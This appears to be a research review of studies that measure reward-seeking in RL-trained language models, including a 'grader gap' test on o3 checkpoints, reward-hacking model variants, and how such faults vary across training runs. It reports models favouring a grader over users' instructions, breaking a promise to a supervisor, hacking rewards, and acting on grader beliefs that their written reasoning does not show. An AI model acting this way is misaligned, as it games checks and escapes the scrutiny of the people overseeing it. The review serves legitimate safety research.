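Most arguments about how RL changes a model's traits are still qualitative, according to *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to compare and test the arguments.

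### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports tests for this tendency in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. In one example, a late checkpoint was told to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Its written reasoning showed that it was responding to the grader, but a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down.

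The researchers therefore changed the beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second

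If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. The grader's and users' preferences need to conflict. Otherwise, a model that had read only that graders like comprehensions might use more of them because it had just read so much about them, or because it assumed that users like them too.

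The o3 checkpoints came from an RL run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set other authorities against each other, the gaps between those authorities stayed fairly flat and near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same held for honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had much more effect on whether it kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a model against misbehaviour may only teach it something new about what graders reward and leave the underlying tendency in place.

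To validate the measure, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because even the unmodified model had a positive gap, a positive gap alone does not indicate heavy reward hacking, and comparing checkpoints is more informative than looking at a single score.

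The measurement is behavioural, and nobody has yet traced the trend in o3 to a component that developers could remove or prevent from forming. Højmark and colleagues cite a related result from Anthropic, whose activation monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. However, a model can be aware of its grader without trying to please it.

### Whether a finding carries over to the next model

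In the parentheses experiment, models trained on the same data learned different rules depending on the random seed. Some learned to count and others learned to check the nesting. A developer who trained one model and found the right rule could have got the wrong one with a different seed. If a recipe produces a fault in 30% of runs, three runs will all be free of it 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time, so three good results are weak evidence that the recipe is safe.

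RL can magnify small differences between runs. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting weights, with the prompts in the same order and the model rating its own answers. Half the runs used one wording of the request for a rating, and half used another. The runs ended up with quite different personas. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but afterwards its claimed identities ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, and the set-up probably encourages divergence, since a change in the model also changes the reward. The runs would diverge less with an external grader.

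Some structure does carry over between training runs. The susceptibility pattern that identifies the induction circuit appears consistently across seeds, although the number of induction heads varies. Wang and Murfet also cite a comparison of two sizes of the Pythia language model. Half of the token groups that susceptibilities identified in the 14-million-parameter model matched SAE features in the 70-million-parameter model. That is encouraging because the comparison was between two methods as well as two sizes, but the other half had no match.

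The evidence across model families is mixed. The grader gap changed much less in Redwood's reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 than in its version of gpt-oss-120b, and this difference matched Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each had learned to hack. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Because o3 and Olmo 3 differ in so many ways, we can't tell from the failed replication which training conditions matter, but developers shouldn't assume that RL always makes a model side more with its grader.

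Faults that come from shared data may transfer more reliably. Ai2's preference data, for example, weakened refusals in both Llama and OLMo models. Fixes can also transfer, at least between similar tasks. The penalty for cheating on number puzzles also stopped cheating at chess. In both cases, the researchers had to test the new model or task to learn whether the fault or fix had transferred.

Few developers can repeat a frontier-scale run several times to see how often a fault appears. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. A developer who sees the grader gap rising could then change the environments or the reward before the run ends.
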